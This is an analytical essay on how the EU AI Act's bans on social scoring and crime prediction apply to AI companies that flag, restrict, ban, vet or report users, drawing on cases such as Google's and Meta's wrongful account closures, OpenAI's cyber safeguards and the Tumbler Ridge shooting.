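Article 5(1)(c) sets no minimum accuracy for a score, but the European Commission lets regulators consider the type of data a company used and how easy that data is to verify.

The accuracy of a company's inference about intent matters mainly to whether its treatment of the user was justified and proportionate. If the company is unsure what the user's behaviour meant, it should give less weight to the worst interpretation when judging how grave the behaviour was.

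In the hypothetical example, banning everyone the detector flagged would exclude about 105 harmless people for each dangerous one, which would be very hard to defend. Even after the review, the company would ban more harmless people than dangerous ones. A weak inference can't support a measure that severe, but it can support a milder one, such as asking flagged users what they are working on or having a person look at the case, which would burden each harmless user much less.

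Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. This is reasonable if a wrongly blocked user loses one answer, but it would not justify closing the user's account.

Withholding dangerous help removes most of the risk from a flagged user, and a company can do it without deciding what kind of person the user is. This matters even for grave dangers, where a company might argue that a 1% chance justifies severe action. If one flagged user in a hundred were building a biological weapon, few people would want the company to wait for proof before acting. But compared with withholding the help, closing the accounts of all hundred or warning other companies about them would add less protection and do much more harm to the other 99 users.

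The effect of a measure also depends on how many people it reaches and how long it lasts. If suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off access to certain models for seven days, unless support restores it sooner. When a business customer gives each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. A mistake about one engineer could then interrupt the work of everyone at the water company for a week.

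A low overall error rate would not excuse mistakes that repeatedly affect the same people. The European Commission says the ban on social scoring can cover unfair treatment of people outside the groups that discrimination law protects, such as those defined by race, religion or age. Security testers and crime writers are not protected groups, but they could still argue that a system treats them unjustifiably if it keeps misclassifying their normal work.

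The company can strengthen its case by checking facts instead of relying on a higher score. It could ask the engineer for proof of employment and written permission to test the controllers, which it can verify, unlike a claim typed into a chat. Before a permanent ban, it should have evidence specific to the engineer, such as a message describing a plan to break into a plant where the engineer has no permission to work.

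## When is a restriction out of proportion to what the user did?

A company can break the social scoring ban even if it keeps its data and penalties inside its own chat service, because the ban's second branch covers treatment that is "unjustified or disproportionate" to a person's social behaviour or its gravity. The water engineer would have to rely on this branch.

### How the Commission weighs a restriction

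Under the European Commission's test, set out in paragraph 167 of the guidelines, treatment without a legitimate aim is unjustified, however mild. A chatbot company that slowed down the accounts of its public critics would fail the test for this reason. Protecting water plants is a legitimate aim, but the restriction also has to serve that aim, and taking away the engineer's image generator would not make any plant safer.

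A regulator then compares the severity of the impact, including any interference with fundamental rights, with the gravity of the behaviour. The Commission refers to the general principle of proportionality. Under this principle in EU law, a measure must be able to achieve its aim, no milder measure would work as well, and the burden on the person must not be excessive. AI companies may find the second condition the hardest to meet, because they can adjust their services so finely that a milder measure nearly always exists.

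The Commission also wants regulators to consider ethics, fairness and social justice, which makes the outcome harder to predict. Treatment can be "unfavourable" without causing harm (paragraph 165), so even a small restriction has to pass the proportionality test, though it will pass more easily than a ban.

### The Commission's examples

In the Commission's example of a municipality that scores residents' trustworthiness, the penalties make the treatment disproportionate. The municipality withdraws public benefits from residents with low scores, imposes other serious penalties and watches them more closely. Some of these residents did break a rule, for instance by paying local taxes late, and a small fine might have been fair. An AI company could make the same mistake by adding up petty breaches, such as sharing a password, asking for copyrighted lyrics and swearing at the chatbot, and concluding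 that the user is dangerous.

In another example, with a much more important aim, a public agency profiles families to find children at risk, using criteria such as the parents' mental health and unemployment. It takes away some children whose parents did little more than miss doctors' appointments or get traffic fines. The Commission treats this as prohibited, so even a serious danger does not justify severe action when the behaviour is weak evidence of that danger. AI companies often cite catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, but they would face the same objection if their evidence were as weak.

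In one of the permitted examples, a car insurer may charge a speeding driver proportionately more, even if the driver has never caused an accident. Insurers can estimate how much more a fast driver costs them, but an AI company has no such figure for a conversation about controllers. In another, an online shop may offer some customers faster refunds, partly because this rewards good behaviour.

### Which measure fits which behaviour?

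Neither the Act nor the guidelines rank the measures an AI company can take. The table applies the Commission's test to seven of them, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What the user loses | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one answer | One piece of help | A request that looks dangerous in itself |
| Use a weaker model | Some quality, for one request or for longer | One suspicious request, or several on the same subject if the change lasts |
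| Ask for ID | Privacy, and access if the user cannot comply | A doubt that the user's identity would help to settle |
| Limit one capability | Help with one kind of work | A specific pattern across conversations, which staff have checked and the user has had a chance to explain |
| Suspend the account | The whole service for a fixed time | Repeated clear breaches after a warning, or a credible sign of imminent harm while staff investigate |
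| Ban the account | The whole service, and perhaps saved work, for good | Grave misuse shown by specific evidence, or breaches that milder measures failed to stop |
| Ban linked accounts | Other ways back in, and perhaps other people's access | Grounds for a ban, plus evidence that the same person controls each account and would misuse it |

How restrictions rank by severity depends partly on the user. Showing a passport is a nuisance for most people, but someone without an accepted document may lose access altogether.

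How much of the service a measure affects can matter more than what the measure is called. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding tool escalated its response in spring 2026. The model refused clearly malicious requests, and a classifier sent suspicious ones to a weaker model. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of a user's requests to the weaker model until the user resolved the flags through trusted access or the restriction lapsed. Rerouting one question about a login is easy to defend, but rerouting all of an engineer's requests also slows down unrelated work, such as work on a billing program.

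A company that has few intermediate measures tends to do too little for a long time and then too much. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, criticised Meta for this in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first case about a permanent account ban. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, but only by blocking live broadcasts, which did not stop the user from making threats in ordinary posts.

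The Board upheld the ban as the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe, partly because the user had ignored so many warnings. It also found a "significant gulf in severity" between losing live broadcasts and losing the account. It suggested making such accounts read-only for a set period, which would stop the user from repeating the violation. The Board applied human rights standards rather than the AI Act, but it asked the same question about milder measures.

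Meta also disabled other accounts linked to the same user. Two had posted material about the same journalist, which gave Meta a separate reason to disable them. For any account that had done nothing wrong, Meta would have to show that the user was likely to misuse it next. An AI company should be even more careful if it links accounts by a shared device or payment card, because the second account may belong to a spouse or colleague.

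### Article 23 as a model

Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, already lists what to consider before suspending someone (Council of the EU, 2022). It covers people who frequently post "manifestly illegal content", which means content that a layperson can see is illegal without any real analysis. A platform must suspend these people for a reasonable period, but only after warning them. The warning should give the reasons and explain how to challenge a suspension.

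The platform must examine each case separately and consider at least four things:

- how many illegal items the person posted in a given period
- what share of everything they posted these items made up
- how grave the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell.

This law may not apply to chatbots, but its criteria would improve many risk profiles. Suppose two users each have ten flagged requests in a month, but one sent 12 requests in total and the other sent 5,000. A simple strike count treats them alike, although flagged requests make up 83% of the first user's activity and 0.2% of the second's. The second user may well be a security professional whose flags are mostly mistakes.

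The criterion on intention is realistic because it takes into account that a platform often cannot tell what someone meant. Intention can still change what response is needed. According to a Facebook study cited by the digital rights group EFF, 75% of 150 accounts reported to authorities over suspected child abuse images had shared the material without malice, for reasons such as outrage or poor humour. Sharing such an image harms the child whatever the reason, so removing it is always right. A warning may be enough to stop someone who shared it in anger, but it would probably not stop someone who trades in it.

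Article 23 would not support suspending the engineer. The engineer was doing nothing illegal, so a layperson could not have recognized illegal activity from the questions. A warning would also have helped, because it would have prompted the engineer to explain the job before losing anything.

Article 23 is a limited model because it requires platforms to suspend people in some cases but does not forbid harsher measures. In their reasons for the law, the legislators left platforms free to set stricter rules for manifestly illegal content related to serious crimes, and to act against other breaches of their terms. The article is also designed for illegal material that is already visible. An AI company may have to act before any harm occurs, and a warning could prompt a real attacker to switch to another service. The company should therefore be able to skip the warning when it has specific evidence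 of imminent danger, but not merely because a risk score is high.

Platforms must also explain in their terms how they judge misuse and decide how long a suspension lasts. Fixed periods, like OpenAI's seven-day limit on access to certain models, fit this requirement well, unlike an open-ended flag.

### The Google account closures

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022, New York Times) describes how Mark, a father in San Francisco, photographed his toddler's swollen genitals in February 2021 to track the problem. A nurse then asked the family to send pictures before a video consultation. Mark's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child abuse material. Google disabled his account two days after he took them.

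Mark lost his email, contacts, family photos and Google phone number. Without the number and the email address, he could not receive the security codes for his accounts with other companies. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal within days without further explanation.

The San Francisco police searched everything Google held about Mark and concluded that "no crime occurred". The investigator could not tell him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He sent the police report to Google, which still refused to restore his account and later told him it would delete the account permanently.

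A father in Houston, Cassio, had almost the same experience that weekend. He was buying a house when Google closed his account. The police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the paediatrician, but Google did not restore his account either.

Google stood by both decisions. It said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's photos and had found an earlier video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it was an innocent family moment. Hill saw the photos and found it understandable that Google had flagged them.

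Google was right to treat the suspicion as serious, and blocking the files while staff investigated would be easy to justify. Cutting off a phone line over the content of a photo folder is harder to justify. Keeping the account closed is hardest to justify once the police had examined far more evidence than Google's reviewers, because little of the original suspicion remained. The case illustrates disproportionate treatment rather than a breach of the ban, since these events came before the AI Act and a flag on a few photos may not be a social score.

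In December 2022 Hill reported on further mistakes. In one case, a mother in Colorado had waited four months to get her account back after her nine-year-old son used an old phone of hers to upload a video of himself dancing naked, according to Tsai (2023), in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*. Google now reviews up to two appeals in child safety cases and restores the account if one succeeds. Hill later told the blog that published *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* that the two fathers never recovered their accounts, although one retrieved some data that Google had given to the police.

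### The Meta account bans

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly banned their Facebook or Instagram accounts, many for supposed child sexual exploitation. More than 500 contacted the BBC, according to the BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta admitted a technical problem with Facebook Groups in June but denied a wider problem. It often reversed bans after the BBC asked about particular cases.

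A former London teacher, whom the BBC called Ryan, lost his Instagram account in May. The BBC understood that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the breach, but Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised, saying he had done nothing wrong. Instagram repeated the mistake hours after the BBC asked Meta about him, banning him again, and he also lost access to Facebook for two days.

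Losing an account can also mean losing support or personal memories. Duncan Edmonstone, who has advanced lung cancer, lost his patient support groups on Facebook for 12 days because Meta thought he had broken its cybersecurity rules. David, from Aberdeen, appealed against a suspension from Instagram on 4 June, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts. He told the BBC that he had lost years of memories (*Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules*, 2025).

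Meta's rules also changed that July to let it disable an account for liking or saving child abuse content. The earlier rules listed only restrictions on some features for users who interacted with such content (Schneider, 2025, *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*). Deliberately saving abuse material is grave and could justify a ban, but a single accidental like could not, so the evidence has to show which happened.

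In July 2026 a Meta spokesman told the New York Times that the company's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and found 10% more violations. He said an older AI system had made all five of the bans the newspaper raised. Even if that is true, a lower error rate does not make a permanent ban proportionate for people who are still wrongly accused. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that users were still losing accounts without a clear explanation by October. Critics accused Meta of censorship because many of the bans affected queer and progressive accounts.

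Something similar may have happened on an AI service. In a post on Google's developer forum, *The service was suspended after using medical image classification*, a user reported losing access to Google's Gemini model a few days after testing it on pathology images. Google rejected the user's appeal. We have only the user's account, but a batch of medical images could plausibly trigger a filter as Mark's photos did.

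### When the user has done nothing wrong

Mark had at least taken the photos that caused the alarm, but a prediction can lead to a restriction even if nobody disputes that everything the user did was allowed. The Commission's example of platforms that profile users for safety does not settle such a case, because it assumes that the user misbehaved.

An AI company would argue that withholding a dangerous capability is a precaution, which requires only a reasonable worry, and not a penalty, which requires guilt. When OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, it called its safeguards "a precautionary approach", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. A chemical supplier may likewise refuse to sell a stranger a barrel of nitric acid without accusing them of anything. If AI companies had to wait for misbehaviour, they could act only after someone had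 tried to cause harm, which might be too late.

The engineer would answer that the treatment is the same whatever the company calls it. The engineer cannot get the help with security code that other customers still get, and may miss a deadline or have to explain to an employer why an AI company is suspicious. People can at least avoid a penalty for breaking a rule by obeying the rule, but the engineer was already obeying the rules and could have avoided the restriction only by not doing the job.

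The wording of the ban also supports the engineer, because it compares the treatment with the person's "social behaviour or its gravity", and blameless behaviour has no gravity. The European Commission also lists the presumption of innocence among the rights that the Article 5 prohibitions aim to uphold, but that right mainly concerns criminal charges, so it supports the engineer only by analogy.

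Asking how to get past a controller's login is dangerous only if the person asking means harm, while fast driving raises the risk whoever is driving. This weakens any comparison the company might draw with an insurer that charges a speeding driver more before the driver has caused any accident. The insurer also only raises the driver's price and doesn't take away the car.

Still, the engineer's argument goes too far if it means that a company may never restrict someone who has done nothing wrong. For example, OpenAI moves users to a teenage version of ChatGPT when it predicts that they are under 18. Being under 18 is not misbehaviour, so a strict requirement of misbehaviour would make this protection unlawful even when the prediction was right. Few people would accept that result, and the legislators surely did not intend it.

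Proportionality depends partly on whether the company restricts everyone or one person. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gated the most sensitive cybersecurity uses of GPT-5.3-Codex at launch and planned to open them to vetted professionals. Users who never had that access did not lose it because of a score, and the argument for precaution is most convincing in that case. The engineer lost access that other customers kept, because of an automated monitor's assessment of one person.

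The most workable reading is probably that a company may act on the risk that a user's behaviour reasonably suggested at the time, even if the behaviour was innocent, but that only limited measures are proportionate to such a risk. It would be defensible to withhold help with one kind of code for a few days while asking the engineer for proof of employment and permission to test the controllers. Once the company received that proof, it would have to restore the help unless it had other evidence. Google went wrong at this stage with the two fathers, because it kept to its decision after new facts should have changed it.

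A prediction alone would not justify banning the engineer, because withholding the dangerous help already removes most of the risk. If the engineer wrote a credible threat against a plant, the company could go further, but it would then be responding to something the engineer had done.

This reading gives companies less room when they rely on personal characteristics. If a model predicted that a user was dangerous based on their profession or location, there would be no suspicious behaviour to compare with the restriction. Age is unusual because it is itself the reason for the protection and the user can prove it. A company that wants to keep a capability away from a risky category of people would do better to withhold it from everyone and let individuals show why they need it.

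### Trusted access as a reward

The ban may cover giving vetted users extra capabilities as well as taking capabilities away from suspects. In paragraph 169, the European Commission explains that preferential treatment for some people implies less favourable treatment of others. It mentions employment support and priority for housing or resettlement, which may be in short supply, so a place for one person can mean none for another. Access to a model is different, because approving one security researcher does not use up another's place, but people who are refused can still lose work to competitors who have it.

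A company would probably rely on the example of the online shop, where customers without privileges keep the standard returns process and get the same refund, only more slowly. OpenAI's trusted access programme was comparable for many tasks in mid-2026. According to OpenAI, the standard version of GPT-5.5 supported secure code review, patching and threat modelling, so a developer who wanted to fix a website had little reason to apply for trusted access.

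But users who need advanced techniques face more than a delay. In OpenAI's later tests, its general model carried out almost none of these requests without approval, while the model reserved for Daybreak Red carried out nearly all of them. For someone whose job is to test logins, the standard service is close to a refusal. An average user's satisfaction therefore doesn't settle whether a standard service is decent, because that depends on what each person needs it for.

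The company has a better reason for the difference than the shop, since these capabilities would be dangerous if everyone had them. That danger can justify a large gap in access, but only if the company chooses trusted users by criteria that relate to it, such as identity checks, account security and permission to test a system. OpenAI's preference for applicants who can strengthen cybersecurity more widely doesn't relate to the danger, though it could be a fair way to allocate scarce staff time.

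It also matters what access users had to begin with. A user complained in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that false cybersecurity flags were taking the model away from people who already had it. Those people could regain it by verifying their identity, but trusted access was not a reward for them because it only restored what other customers had never lost. Similarly, if a company weakened its standard service until most people needed approval for ordinary work, it could no longer defend trusted access as an extra.

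Vetting is hardest on people who are trustworthy but can't prove it in the required form. A refugee may have no document that the verification company accepts. A freelance tester may have a client's written permission but no institution to apply through. Restricting either of them would be out of proportion to their conduct, since neither has done anything wrong.

The social scoring ban may not help users without a passport or employer unless an AI system scored them, for example by treating the lack of either as a sign of risk. The company would then have to justify this treatment. Pointing out that most attackers lack an employer's letter would be a poor justification, because most honest freelancers lack one too.

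Accepting other kinds of proof would solve much of the problem. A freelancer could supply a reference from the client, a professional certificate or a record of vulnerabilities they had responsibly reported. For riskier work, the company could limit access to one project and a few weeks, and have staff check the logs. This would cost more than a passport scan, and a small AI company might not be able to afford it for every applicant. But it would be easier to defend than excluding people only because they lack the right documents.

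## What changes when the aim is to stop crime or a law requires vetting?

A company that screens users to prevent crime must also consider Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, which prohibits using AI to predict whether someone will commit a criminal offence if the prediction is based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. Unlike the social scoring ban, which depends on how people are treated, this ban applies to the prediction itself, so a company could break it without restricting anyone's account.

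The water engineer's label could count as such a prediction, because breaking into a water plant's controls is a crime. The engineer would still probably lose a case under this ban, because the AI company was protecting its own service and its monitor relied on what the engineer had typed. A company that sets out to catch future criminals would have a weaker defense.

### What the crime prediction ban covers

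According to the European Commission, the ban applies only when a practice meets three conditions. First, an AI system assesses or predicts the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence. Second, it does so based solely on profiling, on personality traits and characteristics, or on both. Third, someone places the system on the market, puts it into service specifically to assess or predict that risk, or uses it.

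According to Recital 42, people should be judged on what they do rather than on what software predicts from traits such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, debts and type of car. A police force that predicted terrorism from such traits would break the ban. One that rated children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend had a high rating would probably break it too. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it treated a user as a likely attacker only because they shared a laptop with someone it had banned.

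The ban covers only crimes, so a company may predict who will break its terms without breaking criminal law, for example by sharing a password or sending spam. Predictions about organisations are usually outside the ban too, although a sole trader is protected. Predictions about places are also usually outside it, unless software uses them to rate a person. An AI company may study which cities most attacks come from, but the ban could apply if it then rated people as likely criminals because they live there.

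### What "solely" excludes

A monitor that reads three weeks of chats and estimates what the user will do next is profiling the user, even though all its data is about what the user actually did. Without the word "solely", the ban would cover a system that flagged a detailed murder plan.

The European Commission accepts that a prediction may fall outside the ban if it also rests on "real, substantial and meaningful" elements other than profiling, so a company can't avoid the ban by adding one trivial fact to a profile.

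The ban also expressly exempts AI systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The Commission mainly has in mind cases where a particular person is already under reasonable suspicion.

Read strictly, the word "already" would exclude chatbot monitoring from the exception. A detective has a suspect before turning to the software, whereas a chatbot monitor scans everyone and flags suspects for staff to review. But the Commission applies the exception more generously in one of its examples, where an AI system picks out people in a crowd who seem to be preparing a crime and a human reviews the result before anyone acts. The Commission also says the exception is not the only way to avoid relying "solely" on profiling, so a company that did not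 qualify for it could still argue that it had used more than a profile.

The reviewer has to do more than confirm that the score is high. The Commission cites *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment about software that screens airline passengers for possible links to terrorism and serious crime. In it, the EU Court of Justice required a person to examine each match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives and prevent discrimination.

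### Are a user's messages objective and verifiable facts?

What someone types to a chatbot can presumably count as a fact, since the European Commission treats messages in a chat group that way. In another of its permitted examples, the police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery, and the facts behind the suspicion include "verifiable participation and dialogues in dark web chat groups for purchasing arms".

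The comparison has limits, because someone who negotiates with a seller for a gun has taken a step towards getting one, whereas a conversation with a chatbot might be a plan, a question, a fantasy or a draft of a novel. The company's log proves that an account sent certain words at a certain time, but not who typed them, whether they were true or whether the writer meant them.

The facts must also be "directly linked" to a criminal activity. If a user writes that they have bought a rifle and will take it to a named school on Thursday, the message describes a crime and includes details the police can check. The engineer's question about a controller's login is just as easy to verify, but nothing in it indicates a crime, since a controller's owner may ask the same thing.

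A monitor's conclusions are not facts in this sense. In an example about tax fraud, the Commission describes inferred, predictive information as "non-objective and hard to verify". A note that a user "seems fixated on violence" is therefore weaker evidence than the messages it summarises, and a reviewer who sees only the note has no objective facts to assess.

### When the ban applies to private companies

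Police forces are the main users of crime prediction, but the ban's wording is not limited to them. If it were, police could avoid the ban by hiring a company. In paragraphs 207 to 211 of its guidelines, the European Commission describes when the ban can apply to a private company.

The ban most clearly covers a company that exercises public powers to prevent or investigate crime, or that makes predictions at the request of the police. For example, the police might ask a software company to search bank transactions, messages and public registers for likely human traffickers. The ban can also cover a company if a law requires it to assess the risk that people will commit particular crimes, as anti-money-laundering law requires banks to do.

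Under paragraph 210, the ban does not cover companies that profile customers for "regular business operations and safety", or to protect their finances, if they are not trying to predict a specific offence. Under paragraph 211, it also does not cover ordinary risk assessments that a company makes to protect its private interests, if their connection with crime is "a purely accidental and secondary circumstance".

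These paragraphs don't cover a company that deliberately tries to predict a specific crime without a legal duty or a police request to do so. Such a company fits neither the Commission's examples of companies within the ban nor the description of ordinary business.

### Systems that look for planned attacks

Suppose a monitor detects a user gathering instructions for a bomb over several weeks, and the company withholds further help. The company can reasonably say it is enforcing its own rules on weapons, whether or not the user ever commits a crime.

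A system that estimates whether a user will carry out a shooting is harder to fit into paragraph 210. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, consider whether a flagged user may commit an act of violence. Murder is a specific criminal offence and the assessment is meant to prevent it, so the connection with crime is hardly "accidental". Protecting strangers is not obviously one of the company's "private interests", although companies also want to avoid having a killer among their users.

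A court would probably be reluctant to hold that a company may look for spam but not for signs that a user is planning a massacre. Still, an AI company would be unwise to depend on that reluctance. It has a better defence if its system responds to what users write about weapons, targets and plans, ignores traits such as nationality, and sends the messages themselves to a trained reviewer. Its predictions would then not be based solely on profiling, even if the ban applied to the company.

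OpenAI announced changes in October 2026 that rely on both behaviour and age. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will apply stricter limits to information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence. OpenAI is also working to apply those limits to users it predicts are under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent". A limit on all teenagers resembles a minimum age for buying knives, and doesn't predict that any one of them will attack someone. OpenAI would come much closer to the ban if it gave each teenager a violence rating based on age and habits.

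### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

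Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company's misuse scans had detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained that staff had reviewed the flagged account to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not tell the police, because they did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral.

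About a dozen employees had debated what to do, and some had urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. OpenAI said it alerted the police only about imminent risks because broader reporting could cause unintended harm.

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account's details to the police.

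In the letter, O'Leary promised that OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for referrals, set up direct contacts with Canadian police and improve its detection of repeat violators, giving priority to the most dangerous. It would also periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence. The company had already made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred. O'Leary wrote that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police, but did not say whether it had re-examined other accounts closed under the old one.

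OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

### The lawsuits and the sealed chats

The Associated Press (2026) reported that the parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI in March. By November, families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia had brought 41 lawsuits in a US federal court in California.

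The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the account a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to complaints filed in September, the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Bond that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations played no role in such decisions.

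British Columbia argues in its own lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". No court had tested the allegations when *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported on the filing in September.

In November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss every case, arguing that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as free speech and that the company had no duty to warn the police. Because some users treated ChatGPT like a therapist, one plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, had relied on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI's lawyers replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

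OpenAI is also trying to keep thousands of Van Rootselaar's messages sealed. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to hand over certain documents for a separate investigation, and OpenAI challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) noted that the magazine Mother Jones published what it said was an account of the conversations but did not disclose its sources.

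### Judging the decision without hindsight

The case is good evidence that a monitor can find a dangerous person by reading what they write. It also shows that a ban alone may achieve little, because the company can no longer monitor the user through the closed account, and a determined user can return under another name.

The case doesn't support predicting crime from personal traits. OpenAI's system flagged the account for breaking a rule on violent activities, and staff then read the conversations. If this had happened in Europe, Article 5(1)(d) would probably not have stopped the company from calling the police, because a person would have made that decision based on the user's own messages. But that depends on how concrete the messages were, so nobody can be sure without seeing them.

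We know about this account because its owner later killed people, so the warning may look clearer now than it did then. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI closed that summer and how many of their owners never hurt anyone. Serious violence is rare, so there could be a great many such owners. OpenAI's staff disagreed, which might mean that the leaders ignored good advice or that the evidence was ambiguous.

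It is also uncertain whether a call would have prevented the attack. The RCMP would have had eight months to act, but their options would have depended on the content of the chats and their legal powers. OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today doesn't settle either question, since the company wrote it after learning of the attack.

OpenAI now refers more people to the police. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, but published no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be much more useful if they included how many referrals led the police to a real danger and how many led them to someone who had only been angry or writing fiction. A mistaken referral can bring the police to an innocent person's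 door, which is worse than anything that happened to the engineer.

The flexible criteria also affect the company's legal position. When OpenAI required a target, a means and a time, it based referrals largely on what the user had written. The fewer of these it requires, the more it must rely on an overall judgement of the person, which is closer to what Article 5(1)(d) forbids. Experts in mental health and behaviour may improve that judgement, but it is still not a verifiable fact.

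### Reporting to the police and working for them

In the European Commission's sense, a company is not acting on behalf of the police when it reports a user on its own initiative or only hands over records. Answering a request for records also doesn't involve predicting anything. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 government requests for the content of users' data between July and December 2025, and the company disclosed data in 62 of those cases.

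If the police instead sent OpenAI a list of names and asked which person was most likely to attack someone, the company would be predicting crime for them. The ban would then apply if OpenAI relied solely on profiles. OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts for passing on warnings quickly, but requests like this could later come through the same contacts.

Canada's government has responded to the wider problem with Bill C-34, which had not become law by October, when Department of Justice Canada examined its effect on constitutional rights in *Bill C-34* (2026). The bill would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in crisis situations, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault explains that companies would also have to describe any protocols for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they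 use them.

As described, this is a duty to be open about referrals, not to make them. An opinion article in The Epoch Times, *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, still warns that the bill could expose more private chats to police review. The worry is plausible, since a company that must publish its criteria after a massacre has reason to make them broad.

### Does a legal duty to vet protect a company?

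A legal duty to vet users could, on its own, leave an AI company worse off, though the company might welcome being able to say that it had no choice. The European Commission treats the laws that require banks to vet customers as strong support for that vetting, but the support comes from what those laws contain, not from the duty alone.

EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to screen their customers for signs of money laundering, and this duty can bring a bank within the ban on crime prediction. According to the Commission, a bank that complies with the anti-money-laundering law is outside the ban. If the bank uses AI, it must rely only on the data that the law specifies, which must be objective and verifiable, and people must check the predictions.

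The Commission is a little more cautious about social scoring, saying that compliance with sector laws "may" keep a practice outside that ban if the law specifies the relevant data and ensures that the treatment is justified and proportionate. A law that merely required AI companies to identify dangerous users would do neither. It could bring them within Article 5(1)(d) by giving them a duty to predict crimes, without giving them the grounds that banks have for staying outside it.

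The comparison with banks is also imperfect because money laundering takes place through transactions, so a bank that examines payments may be looking at the crime itself. An AI company usually sees only words that come before a possible crime, and most people who write similar words will never commit one.

### Vetted access in the EU code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the closest the EU has come to officially encouraging the vetting of AI users. Independent experts drafted it to help AI developers comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risks, such as helping people make biological weapons or launch major cyberattacks.

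Developers who sign the code agree to use appropriate safety measures. The chapter's examples include monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse some requests, and releasing it in stages. A developer could first give API access only to vetted users, then widen access as it learned how people used the model.

This helps a company that runs a trusted access programme show that its aim is legitimate and that withholding a dangerous capability from the public is a recognised precaution. But the code is voluntary, and it mentions vetted access only as an example. The chapter does not specify what a developer may ask applicants, which records it may consult or how a rejected applicant can appeal. OpenAI could follow it by checking a security researcher's passport and professional certificate, while another developer could buy applicants' shopping histories and still claim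 to follow it. That claim would not protect the developer from the social scoring ban.

The code also does little to justify the engineer's restriction, because staged release concerns new capabilities, not help that a customer already had.

### American rules on identifying customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet, to collect and verify details such as the names, addresses and payment methods of foreign customers. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained certain powerful AI models. The proposal resembled the scheme that Egan and Heim had suggested a few months earlier. It was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked an executive order on AI that had been part of its basis.

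Even a final rule of this kind would do little to help a company that screens chatbot users. It would apply to people who rent computers, not people who ask a finished model for help. It would also require a company only to identify its customers, not to estimate their intentions. An identity check alone is already outside the social scoring ban, so companies mainly need help with the evaluation that follows. A duty under American law would not by itself make that evaluation lawful in Europe.

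### No list of data for judging AI misuse

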